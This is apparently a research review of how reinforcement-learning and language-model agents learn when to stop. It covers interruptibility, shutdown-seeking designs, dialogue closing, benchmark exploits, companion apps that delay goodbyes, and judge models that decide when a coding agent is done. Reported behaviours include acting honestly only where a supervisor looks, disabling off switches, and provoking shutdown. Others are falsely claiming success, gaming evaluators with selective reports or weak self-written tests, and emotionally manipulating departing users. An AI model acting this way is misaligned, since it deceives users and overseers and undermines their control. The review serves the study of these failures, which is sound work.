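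The penalties during the interruption matter too. Suppose the system ended the episode on the tile after five steps instead of holding the agent there, and the goal was five steps further on. If the goal were worth less than 5, being stopped would be better for the agent than walking to the goal, so a policy gradient agent would have an incentive to be interrupted.

Leike and colleagues list policy gradient and Sarsa as methods that are not safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all methods like policy gradient can easily be made so. This matters for language models because PPO and GRPO, which are used to train them, are policy gradient methods.

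### When a supervisor changes the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, explain these differences more generally. In their model, the agent submits a policy, and something else, such as a supervisor or a damaged motor, may alter the action before it takes effect. They work out what each algorithm actually optimises in this setting.

In the main example, the agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In each task, it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the exploit earns 1 and 3. The agent can also abort, which ends the episode with a reward of −3. If it enters the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in simulation, and forces it to abort if the policy would use the exploit there. In 10% of episodes, the agent gets the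 task it did not choose, so that it gains experience of both.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm learned the same policy in all of its runs. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's correction, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. Evolution strategies try slightly different policies and move toward those that earn the most reward. The last column gives the average reward calculated from the rules.

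| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Honest | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning repeatedly triggers the same intervention. Each time the supervisor forces it to abort, the algorithm attributes the −3 to "abort", so the estimated value of "exploit" stays at 3. Empirical Sarsa learns that the real task usually goes badly and avoids it, but does not learn to change the behaviour that triggers the intervention. Evolution strategies find the best policy for the reward, which is to behave well only where the supervisor looks. An agent that always worked honestly and chose the real task would average 1.8.

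Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Virtual Sarsa learns from its own behaviour, but it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which can learn from another agent's behaviour. This usual distinction between algorithms therefore does not predict which ones respond to a supervisor.

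An agent that ignores changes to its actions can also behave badly. In a second gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Langlois and Everitt ran all four algorithms on the off-switch test and on a simplified version of the whisky gridworld. The two that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided the whisky.

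This analysis applies to an overseer's ending only if the ending can be expressed as an action the agent could have taken itself. The example met this condition because the supervisor ended the episode by forcing the agent to abort. If a stop moves the agent directly to an absorbing state, it is an ordinary event in the environment, and Q-learning will learn to avoid or seek it like any other. A judge that closes a conversation usually doesn't replace anything the language model wrote. The model's reward reflects the early ending, and training for higher reward can respond to that. Designers who want the model to be indifferent to these endings have to build indifference into the ending value, as exact bootstrapping does.

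### Agents designed to seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose deliberately making the stop attractive by giving an advanced AI a single final goal, to be shut down. Designers would put obstacles in its way and remove them once it had done useful work. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by a code, and the AI would work in exchange for access to the safe. If it learned to break the code, it would switch itself off before using that skill on anything else.

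Goldstein and Robinson see three advantages in giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. Shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might keep using resources to make sure it had succeeded, whereas an AI that has shut down can do nothing further. The goal also works as a tripwire, since an AI that escaped human control would turn itself off. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that an AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing it, and might disconnect the button so that it could keep doing so. One solution they mention, following Martin and colleagues, is to make all rewards negative, so the change of sign that caused trouble for the driving model would be deliberate.

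The main objection comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who warned in 2015 that an AI that values shutdown will manipulate people into shutting it down. If people switch off AIs that behave badly, an AI that wants to be shut down has a reason to behave badly, and to do more damage if people don't respond to minor misconduct.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI that misbehaves to get itself shut down fails safely. If an AI meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures, its owners switch it off, learn from the failure and adjust the next version. They also suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power so far that it barely runs and cannot speed up the process. Suppose the AI values shutdown at 1 and discounts it by a factor of 0.95 per step. Shutdown is worth 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 if the AI earns it by finishing a 10-step task,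 and 0.95² ≈ 0.90 if it provokes its owners, which takes 2 steps. The slow shutdown must add more than 8 steps to make provocation the worse choice.

That reply depends on the damage being small enough to learn from, and on the owners recognising misbehaviour. They can easily recognise disturbing pictures, but not partial work that looks complete. An AI whose owners shut it down quickly after good work would have a strong incentive to pass off unfinished work as done, and the owners would never trigger the slow shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson accept that manipulation may make these systems less useful. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving the deployed systems other goals, though those systems would lack the tripwire.

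An AI whose goal is to shut down might fail to do so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value steps toward shutdown for their own sake. It could stay on indefinitely to keep collecting reward for taking those steps.

Soares and colleagues preferred an AI that is indifferent to its shutdown button. They tried to balance its ordinary goals against a shutdown goal so exactly that it would never gain from the button being pressed or left alone. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that training could produce such a precise balance. Thornley (2024) finds a similar difficulty in *The shutdown problem*. Its three theorems suggest that agents which satisfy a few apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) responds that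 the assumptions behind this problem need more defence before they can support fears of catastrophe. It also argues that designers need to know where resistance to shutdown comes from and how common it is before they give up performance to prevent it.

### Helping a person decide when to take over

Whatever the agent's incentives are, the person with the stop button also has to use it well. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies an agent whose training is finished, so it can't learn to avoid or invite interventions. A person can take over for a fixed number of steps, with a fixed penalty each time. Someone who doesn't know the agent's weaknesses will incur that penalty by taking over when the agent is doing fine, and will fail to step in when it needs help.

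Menkes and colleagues show the person a few recordings of the agent beforehand. A program chooses them by training a simple model on each candidate set and searching for the set whose model best predicts the agent's actions in other situations.

The study tested this on a simulated highway with an agent that drove well in three lanes but only accelerated or only braked in the leftmost one. Each of the 160 participants watched five recorded episodes, then answered ten questions by choosing which of two paused scenes called for a takeover. On the five questions that had a correct answer, participants who had seen a high-scoring set of recordings did better than those who had seen a low-scoring set (p = 0.02). This shows that the choice of recordings matters, but every participant watched some, so the study did not test whether watching recordings is better than watching nothing.

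In an earlier pilot study, participants had to pick out the agent they had seen from several others. Those who had seen a collision tended to pick an agent that crashed, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. A person who has seen one crash may therefore watch for crashes and miss the other situations in which the agent needs help.

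## How do dialogue agents learn to close a conversation?

Two people can't end a phone call by just going silent, because the silence would sound as though one of them had missed a turn. "Opening Up Closings" (1973), by the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, describes how speakers solve this problem together. One says something like "well" or "OK" without adding a new topic. The other can then raise anything still unmentioned or pass in the same way, and after that they exchange goodbyes. If one speaker skips this step, the other may lose the chance to say something important.

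Training a dialogue agent takes thousands of conversations, so researchers usually replace the human partner with a simulated user. They must then specify when a conversation is over. In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2017), a simulated restaurant customer can choose an "end" action, and dialogues are limited to 20 turns. In *WeaSuL* (Khandelwal, 2021), a simulated chat stops when the agent gives a dull reply such as "I don't know", nearly repeats its previous reply or reaches 20 turns. In other systems, the user quits after running out of patience, or the agent ends the dialogue by giving its answer.

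An agent can trigger some of these endings at will. Khandelwal's program ends a conversation after a dull reply, which it recognises by matching replies against nine stock phrases. An agent that lost reward at every turn could therefore learn to end the conversation early by producing one of those phrases. Khandelwal warns that a constant penalty per turn may lead to premature endings, and uses a learned score for each reply instead.

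### The price of one more question

*Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (Dhingra, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes KB-InfoBot, a system built to help people find a film from half-remembered details. At each turn the agent either asks for a detail, such as the director, or ends the dialogue by presenting a ranked list of five films. It receives a penalty of 0.1 per turn. If the right film is on the list, the agent earns 2 for first place, 1.6 for second and so on down to 0.4 for fifth. If the film is missing, or the dialogue runs past ten turns, the agent loses 1.

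These numbers fix how much accuracy a turn is worth. Suppose the agent would put the right film first with probability p and otherwise miss it. Ignoring discounting, answering now is worth

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1.

One more question lowers the reward by 0.1, so it is worth asking only if it raises p by more than 0.1/3, or about 3.3 percentage points. If the film would only make fifth place, the gap between success and failure shrinks from 3 to 1.4, and the question has to raise p by about 7 points. A question that is certain to move the film from second place to first adds 0.4 to the reward, which offsets the penalty for four turns.

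The agent can also give up by presenting a worthless list, which scores −1. Continuing for k more turns and then succeeding with probability p has an expected score of 3p − 1 − 0.1k, so giving up is better when p is below k/30. For six more turns, the agent should give up if its chance of success is under 20%.

This is premature closure if the designer added the penalty only to discourage rambling, because an agent that gives up at 15% is then abandoning users it could have helped. But if each turn really is as bad for the user as losing a thirtieth of the difference between the best result and a failure, the agent is saving the user's time. In either case, the agent can't gain by persuading anyone, because a program checks whether the film is on the list.

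### What training did to length and success

Dhingra and colleagues compared trained agents with agents that followed hand-written rules. They also varied what the policy received from the database: nothing, the results of an exact search, or a probability for every film, which reflected the agent's uncertainty about what the user had said. The table gives averages over 5,000 simulated dialogues, with the rule-based agent first and the trained agent second.

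| Database and policy's view of it | Turns | Success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 5.04 → 2.65 | 64% → 56% | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| Medium, none | 5.05 → 3.32 | 77% → 76% | 0.74 → 0.87 |
| Largest, exact search | 4.84 → 2.88 | 65% → 62% | 0.42 → 0.53 |
| Medium, probabilities | 3.94 → 3.37 | 76% → 80% | 0.83 → 0.98 |

In the bottom row, the trained agent is both faster and more accurate, so it is simply more efficient. In the top row, it saves 2.4 turns, but its success rate falls by 8 points. A top-ranked success adds as much reward as saving 30 turns, so the 2.4 turns saved exactly offset the 8 points lost, and the reward hardly changed. A user who cared mainly about finding the film would have been better off with the rule-based agent.

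Part of the early answering had a different cause. On the medium database, the trained agent with exact search took 3.07 turns and succeeded 75% of the time, while the one that saw probabilities took 3.37 turns and succeeded 80% of the time with the same reward. According to Dhingra and colleagues, the first agent tended to answer as soon as the search returned few films, even if they were the wrong ones, because it had no information about how reliably it had understood the user. Measuring the effect of the penalty would require training the same agent with several penalties.

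Liu and Lane used a reward with no turn penalty. After each turn, the agent earned the change in a score measuring how well it had met the customer's request. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the agent gains from ending early only if the score would otherwise fall. Liu and Lane first trained an agent and a simulated customer to imitate recorded dialogues, then applied reinforcement learning to the agent alone or to both.

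| Training | Success | Turns in successful dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.3% | 6.46 |
| Agent, REINFORCE | 50.2% | 6.47 |
| Agent, A2C | 50.6% | 6.03 |
| Both, REINFORCE | 61.1% | 5.12 |
| Both, A2C | 64.7% | 6.71 |

REINFORCE, like A2C, is a policy gradient method. Success rose in every case, but length fell clearly in only one, so agents could learn the task without learning to rush. However, the lengths cover only successful dialogues, and most premature closures would be among the failures. In the last two rows, the party that could end the dialogue also learned during training and shared the agent's reward. Liu and Lane kept some randomness in the customer's choices during testing, partly to prevent the customer and agent from cooperating so closely that they exploited the game.

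### A witness who loses patience

Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2026), in *Dialogue Telemetry*, tested what happens when bad questioning makes the other party leave. Their agent interviews a simulated witness about a missing person and has to cover eight topics, such as last known location and medical needs. A language model wrote the witness's answers in advance. The agent receives a small penalty each turn and a reward of 10 if it covers every topic within 25 turns.

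A stalling index rises when the agent keeps asking about the same topic and gets similar answers with little new information. In one condition, the interview broke off as soon as the index reached 0.10, to represent a frustrated witness. The researchers trained three versions of the agent, 25 times each:

- The version that could not see the index learned essentially nothing.
- The version that could see it did no better.
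- The version that could see it and also lost reward in proportion to it learned steadily.

When stalling did not end the interview, the second version did best, and the extra penalty only made the agent too cautious.

Panagopoulos and colleagues say the first version failed because it couldn't detect what triggered the ending. That can't be the whole explanation, since the second version could see the index. Another possible explanation is the reward. A stop carries no penalty of its own and spares the agent the remaining per-turn penalties, so an agent that seldom covers all eight topics has little reason to avoid one. With a penalty of 0.1 per turn and 20 turns to go, for example, being stopped would be better than continuing whenever the chance of finishing was below 20%. The agents may not have learned to annoy the witness, though, since results would also be flat if they never came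 across a successful interview to learn from.

### Conceding and holding out

In a negotiation, accepting an offer ends the conversation, so an agent that concedes too readily also ends it too early. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) had pairs of negotiators divide a few books, hats and balls. Each side had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points. Either side could end the conversation by declaring a deal, and both then stated what they thought they had agreed. If their statements conflicted, both scored zero. After ten turns, they could also leave without a deal, and both would score zero.

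The first model only imitated human negotiators, and it compromised too easily. It had no reward to maximise, so an incentive can't explain this. One likely cause is that such a model chooses words by how probable they are. People have few ways to say yes and many ways to phrase a counter-offer, so any particular acceptance tends to be more probable than any particular counter-offer.

Lewis and colleagues then tried two remedies. They trained the model with reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation model. They also added planning, in which the model simulated how the conversation might continue after each candidate reply and chose the reply with the best expected score. The table gives results against people, who believed they were talking to other people.

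| Model | Talks ending in a deal | Model's score per deal | Model's score over all talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Planning | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Both | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The model with both remedies negotiated for longer, averaging 7.2 turns compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and won better deals. But people walked away so often that its overall score was no higher than before. Against the imitation model, the same agent reached a deal 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points. Its training partner gave in to repeated demands, but people often preferred zero points to giving in. The agent had learned when its simulated partner would close the conversation, which did not reliably predict when a person would.

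The same model also picked up a habit that resembles trying to end the negotiation. It would open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated the people it was talking to. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues these words usually came near the end and the other side rarely negotiated further, so the model predicted that using them would get its offer accepted. If so, it was using closing phrases to get a deal on its own terms. This explanation is a conjecture, and training may not be the only source of the habit, because the model also planned its replies.

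### Customer-service agents that give up

τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has an agent talk to a simulated customer and update a company's records according to written rules. The score depends on the final state of the database and, in some tasks, on whether the agent's replies contain a required piece of text. In some tasks the rules forbid what the customer wants, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

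An agent can reach that outcome by leaving the conversation. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that immediately returns without doing anything passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It also looks perfectly reliable, since it passes the same tasks on every attempt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) counts slightly fewer retail tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, 5 out of 115 (about 4%).

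Several capable models scored below the do-nothing agent. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of 50 airline tasks, but GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort passed 30% and GPT-4.1 passed 16%. If a developer used this score as a training reward, a policy at GPT-5's level that could not tell which requests to refuse would gain 8 points by abandoning every customer immediately. The leaderboard tested finished models, so its results show the incentive but not whether training would produce such a policy.

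*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies refusals as the tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where scoring the outcome and scoring the behaviour give different results. A behaviour score could distinguish an agent that checked the rules and refused from one that never checked them.

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent guides a customer through fixing their own phone. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes giving up too early as the main failure in these tasks. The agent gives up by transferring the customer to a human or by telling them that nothing more can be done.

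The researchers added a program that checks these hand-offs before they take effect. In advance, a language model turns the company's policy into a checklist of repairs for each type of problem. When the agent tries to hand over, a second model judges which problem the customer has, whether it is fixed and which steps the agent has tried or ruled out. If a required step is still open, the program withholds the message and lists the missing steps. The agent gets one chance to revise, and its next proposal goes through unchecked. A condition that nobody has discussed does not count as ruled out, so the agent must ask whether a customer is travelling before dismissing roaming as the cause.

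All eight models tested on telecom improved with this program. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 74.6% to 82.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The program also checked changes to the customer's settings, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the hand-off check. The models' weights didn't change, which suggests that in many of the failed attempts the models stopped when they were able to finish the task. The results don't show where the tendency to stop came from.

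The researchers turned off the hand-off check for airline tasks after offline tests in which it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in successful attempts. An early hand-off was therefore often the right move in those tasks. Penalising every hand-off to fix the telecom problem could teach the agent to keep airline customers waiting for something the rules don't allow.

### Learning when to abandon a sales call

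People can also persist too long. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) studied 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications company tried to sell electricity contracts to its mobile customers. Only 5.5% led to a sale, and the failed calls lasted almost three minutes on average. Salespeople tended to wait for the customer to say "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), but customers said this in the first minute of only 7.4% of the failed calls.

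Manzoor and colleagues trained a language model to listen silently to sales calls and decide when to end them. A sale is worth 1 and quitting is worth 0, minus the sales that the time spent waiting could have produced on other calls. At a 5.5% success rate and an average length of 195 seconds, a minute on other calls would produce about 0.017 of a sale. Two more minutes are therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a sale is above about 3.4%.

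For each recorded call, the researchers used hindsight to work out when quitting would have been best, then trained GPT-4.1 to give that answer from the transcript up to that point. This is possible because a silent listener doesn't affect the call by waiting, so the recording shows exactly what would have happened next. When an overseer ends an episode, the learner normally doesn't get that information.

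They tested one version that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds and another that could also quit after 30 seconds. They also ran both, without retraining, on a campaign held six months later for a cheaper brand.

| Campaign | Decision points | Sales kept | Call time saved | Expected change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 and 90 s | 128 of 132 | 36% | +33% |
| Original | 30, 60 and 90 s | 110 of 132 | 54% | +37% |
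| Later | 60 and 90 s | 328 of 405 | 29% | +10% |
| Later | 30, 60 and 90 s | 275 of 405 | 48% | +16% |

The agent that achieved the 54% saving lost one sale in six, although the paper's abstract describes it as preserving "nearly all sales". Quitting earlier was still the right choice under its reward, because the expected sales from new calls outweighed the lost ones. Those extra sales are calculated on the assumption that the company has plenty of equally promising customers to call next. In the later campaign, the version with three decision points cut off almost a third of the calls that would have ended in a sale.

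Here the overseer learned the stopping rule, and the people it watched could not respond to it because the test used recorded calls. In live use, salespeople who earn a bonus for sales might learn to open their calls in whatever way keeps the overseer from ending them.

### Companions that delay a goodbye

AI companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, make money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases, so their makers earn more when users stay. The user decides when to leave these conversations, and often announces it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets. In some of these datasets, more than half of the longest conversations included one.

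They then examined how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss or pretending to physically hold them back.

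| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average over the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, which fits an explanation based on revenue. But Chai shows advertisements, as PolyBuzz and Talkie do, and had a much lower rate than either. The audit also can't show whether the behaviour came from training the models on session length, from the characters' instructions, or from the romantic fiction and chat logs that language models learn from.

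The tactics keep people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. When the companion replied with a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. This reply exploits the step Schegloff and Sacks described, in which a speaker who is about to leave gives the other a last chance to bring something up.

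Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained part of the extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. In the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people said again that they wanted to leave in 75.4% and responded politely in 42.8%.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. A policy rewarded for minutes in the current session would get more reward by delaying a goodbye, even if the user never came back. If the reward also counted later sessions, the delay could lower it, especially if the companion sounded needy or coercive, since those replies put people off the most.

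## What happens when a judge model decides that an agent's task is done?

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave their coding agent a command called /goal, which keeps the agent working over many turns until it meets a condition typed by the user. The two commands appeared within days of each other. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr pointed out to VentureBeat that Anthropic's Claude Code uses a second model to judge whether the work is finished, while OpenAI's Codex leaves that decision to the model that did the work.

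### Who declares the work finished

Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) lists the Claude Code command among that week's new features. The evaluator, by default a small Haiku model, returns a verdict of "met", "not yet met" or "impossible", with a short reason. After "not yet met", the agent uses the reason to guide its next turn. Claude Code records the goal as achieved after "met" and as failed after "impossible". VentureBeat described only two verdicts at launch, so Anthropic may have added "impossible" later.

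Anthropic's documentation also lists exits that bypass the evaluator. The user can clear the goal at any time. Claude Code clears it after an error that only the user can fix, such as an exhausted credit balance. If the agent answers the evaluator for several turns without using any tools, Claude Code returns control to the user but leaves the goal set.

Users set a turn limit by writing it into the condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against the limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. An agent that miscounts its turns could therefore end the work early with a verdict of "met".

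Codex has no separate evaluator unless the user adds one. According to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, it stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI /goal*, explains that the agent reports its decision through a tool call that includes its reasoning. It can mark the goal as achieved, or as unmet if something outside its control blocks the work. The run also ends when the token budget runs out.

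Codex inserts instructions between turns to discourage the agent from stopping early. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes them as a completion audit. The agent has to turn the objective into a list of deliverables and match each one to evidence. It must not treat passing tests as proof if the objective asks for more than the tests cover. The same model does both the work and the audit, so a requirement it misunderstood at the start may also be missing from its list.

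Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that change code across thousands of software components without direct supervision. When an agent finishes, ordinary programs format, build and test the code. A language model then compares the change with the original instructions and can veto it.

The judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects its work in half of those, so roughly one session in eight ends with the veto still in place. The most common reason for a veto is that the agent went beyond its instructions, for instance by tidying up code that nobody had asked it to touch, so the veto rate doesn't measure early stopping. It also doesn't show how often the judge approves bad work, because Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge's accuracy.

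| | Claude Code goal | Codex goal | Spotify's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A second model | The working agent | Fixed checks, then a second model |
| Basis for the decision | The condition and the conversation | The objective and the agent's own checks | The code change and the instructions |
| Way to give up | Evaluator finds the goal impossible | Agent marks the goal unmet | None described |

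Spotify's judge reads the code but not the agent's account of it, so a flattering account can't influence the verdict, though it might influence Claude Code's evaluator.

### Routes to a favourable verdict

An agent in Claude Code's loop can get a verdict of "met" by doing the work, and Anthropic advises users to write conditions that make it easy to prove the work is done. A good condition specifies one measurable end state, the command that demonstrates it, and anything that must not change along the way.

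The agent can also report its work selectively, since the evaluator sees only the conversation. Anthropic documents this weakness but gives no measurements, so we can only infer that agents exploit it. A constraint such as "no other test file is modified" looks especially vulnerable, because the evaluator may have to notice a single edit in a long conversation. Users can replace the evaluator with a script that checks the result directly. The agent's account of its work doesn't affect the script's result, but a program that exits before its tests run can still pass the check.

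Another route is to satisfy a weak check that the agent wrote itself. Suppose a user asks for a new function with passing tests, and the agent writes both. In DeepMind's MONA project, an agent learned to test only that an empty list produced an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. An evaluator reading that conversation would see a real test that the program passed. Experiments show that agents rely on such weak checks, but not how often a judge accepts them.

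Finally, the agent can argue that the goal is impossible. The documentation confirms that the evaluator can end the task for this reason and that it decides from the conversation, so the agent's account of the obstacles could sway the decision. We can again only infer whether agents get this verdict on tasks they could have completed.

If these verdicts were used in training, the agent's incentive to seek an "impossible" verdict would depend on how the developer treated it. If the verdict earned no reward and extra turns carried no penalty, the agent would have no reason to seek it. But developers may want to remove impossible tasks from the training data, since no policy can solve them. Removing tasks based on the judge's verdict would have the same effect as discarding stopped episodes. The agent would benefit from an "impossible" verdict whenever its attempt was going worse than average.

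A judge can also end the work too early by mistake, even if the agent is doing its best to continue. The risk accumulates because the evaluator gives a verdict after almost every turn. If it wrongly accepts unfinished work 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in ten turns is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If errors are independent, a 1% chance per turn of a wrong "impossible" verdict grows to about 40% over 50 turns. They probably aren't independent, because the same model reads much of the same conversation each time, and this would lower both figures. On the other hand, each refusal comes with a reason, so the agent learns what the evaluator found missing and can supply either the missing work or a more convincing description of it.

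### How often agents declare failed work finished

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare agents' own reports of success with a hidden check. In both, the agent or a fixed limit ended the attempt, with no judge involved. The benchmarks therefore measure the problem that goal commands are supposed to solve, not how agents behave when a judge decides whether they are done.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research paper, its code and a fresh Linux machine. Each agent had to get the code ready to run and write a report with a status of SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED. A hidden program then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. Five models attempted 51 tasks each, and 181 of the 255 runs failed.

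| Model | Runs passed | Failed runs ended by the agent | Of these, reported SUCCESS | Of these, reported PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 12 of 25 | 12 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 5 of 27 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 15 of 37 | 15 | 0 |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 28 of 45 | 11 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 42 of 47 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 102 of 181 | 60 | 32 |

The other 79 failed runs reached a limit on time or steps. Agents also ended 59 runs that passed, one of them with a PARTIAL report, so at most 58 SUCCESS reports in these runs were true. Another 60 were false, so a user who relied on a SUCCESS report would have been wrong at least half the time.

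Wang and colleagues also count the 32 PARTIAL reports as mismatches, but this seems too harsh. In one case, GPT-5.4-Mini could not adapt a 2011 storage system to modern software libraries and reported that the setup was incomplete. It gave up on a task that GPT-5.3-Codex completed, but its report was not misleading.

Runs that the agent ended passed more often (37%) than runs that hit a limit (16%). This gap was large for the three strongest models and small or absent for the other two.

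In 86 of the 102 cases where an agent stopped on failed work, it had tested something relevant by running a real script, program or training command from the project. In the other 16, it had only imported a library, run a toy example or written the report. Wang and colleagues use "self-validation drift" for checks that test the wrong target or demand too little.

GPT-5.3-Codex did this with AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. It installed the project's own library, wrote a test with a toy model, saw the test pass, reported SUCCESS and stopped. The hidden check ran the project's real training script, which crashed because the agent hadn't installed another library the script needs.

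The instructions may have encouraged such stops, because they told agents to run "a simple smoke test" instead of the full experiments and to call the finish tool as soon as the setup was complete. But they also warned that the user would later run experiments in the same folder, so a setup that couldn't run the paper's script didn't meet the request.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of work: writing code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls or opening a microwave. The agent ends an attempt by calling a function named "done" and stating whether it succeeded. Nine combinations of model and agent software made 75 attempts each. The reference software in the table is a standard program that Lyu and colleagues wrote for the test.

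| System | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference software | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |
| All nine systems | 491 | 74 (15.1%) | 72 | 345 |

A judge that accepted every claim of success would have been wrong in 3 of 57 cases with GPT-6 Astra and in 13 of 49 with Claude Opus 5 on the reference software. The last row also shows that most failures did not come from stopping early. In 345 of the 491 failed attempts, the agent made no claim, nearly always because it had run out of actions or simulated time. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts.

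Neither benchmark offers a general definition of stopping too early. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, propose one for examining recorded runs. They write it as

premature termination = ¬goalMet(final output, end requirements),

where ¬ means "not". A program extracts the end requirements from the instructions, and a language model decides whether the final output satisfies them. The opposite fault, which they call a termination miss, occurs when the agent keeps working after it has produced its final answer.

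This definition is easy to apply, but unlike the one in *Knowing When to Stop*, it ignores whether the agent could have done better by continuing. It also depends on the final output, so a confident report with every required heading might satisfy it even if the underlying software doesn't work, as in the AdaLoRA case.

Bi and colleagues also tested how well models diagnose failures from a record of the run. They planted ten types of failure, including premature termination, in runs that had succeeded. When GPT-5.1 read a whole run at once, it named the right type of failure in only 18 to 19% of cases. A method that broke the run into steps and checked for each type separately raised this to about 45%. Newer models may do better, and approving a task is easier than classifying its faults. Even so, a judge that can read the full conversation won't necessarily find the problem in it.

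### Poor self-checking and limited context

Honest mistakes could explain much of this evidence. Across all of *CodeActionBench*, agents falsely claimed success 74 times but falsely claimed failure only twice. The stopping rule would produce this pattern even in an agent with no bias toward reporting success. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded calls "done", and the error is recorded, while one that wrongly believes it has failed usually tries again. Each time an agent checks its work, it has another chance to wrongly conclude that it has succeeded and end the attempt.

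The *DeployBench* results also fit this explanation, since most agents ran a relevant check and believed the result. But the results don't rule out other causes, because an agent that deliberately chose an easy check would leave a similar record.

Limited context is known to cause some early finishes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrapped up tasks as its context filled. This cause seems less likely in *DeployBench*. GPT-5.4-Mini ended more failed runs than any other model, yet it processed the fewest tokens, about 0.65 million per task, while three other models each processed more than 2 million. These totals count text again each time the model rereads it, so they only roughly indicate how full the context was.

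### Does the agent model its grader?

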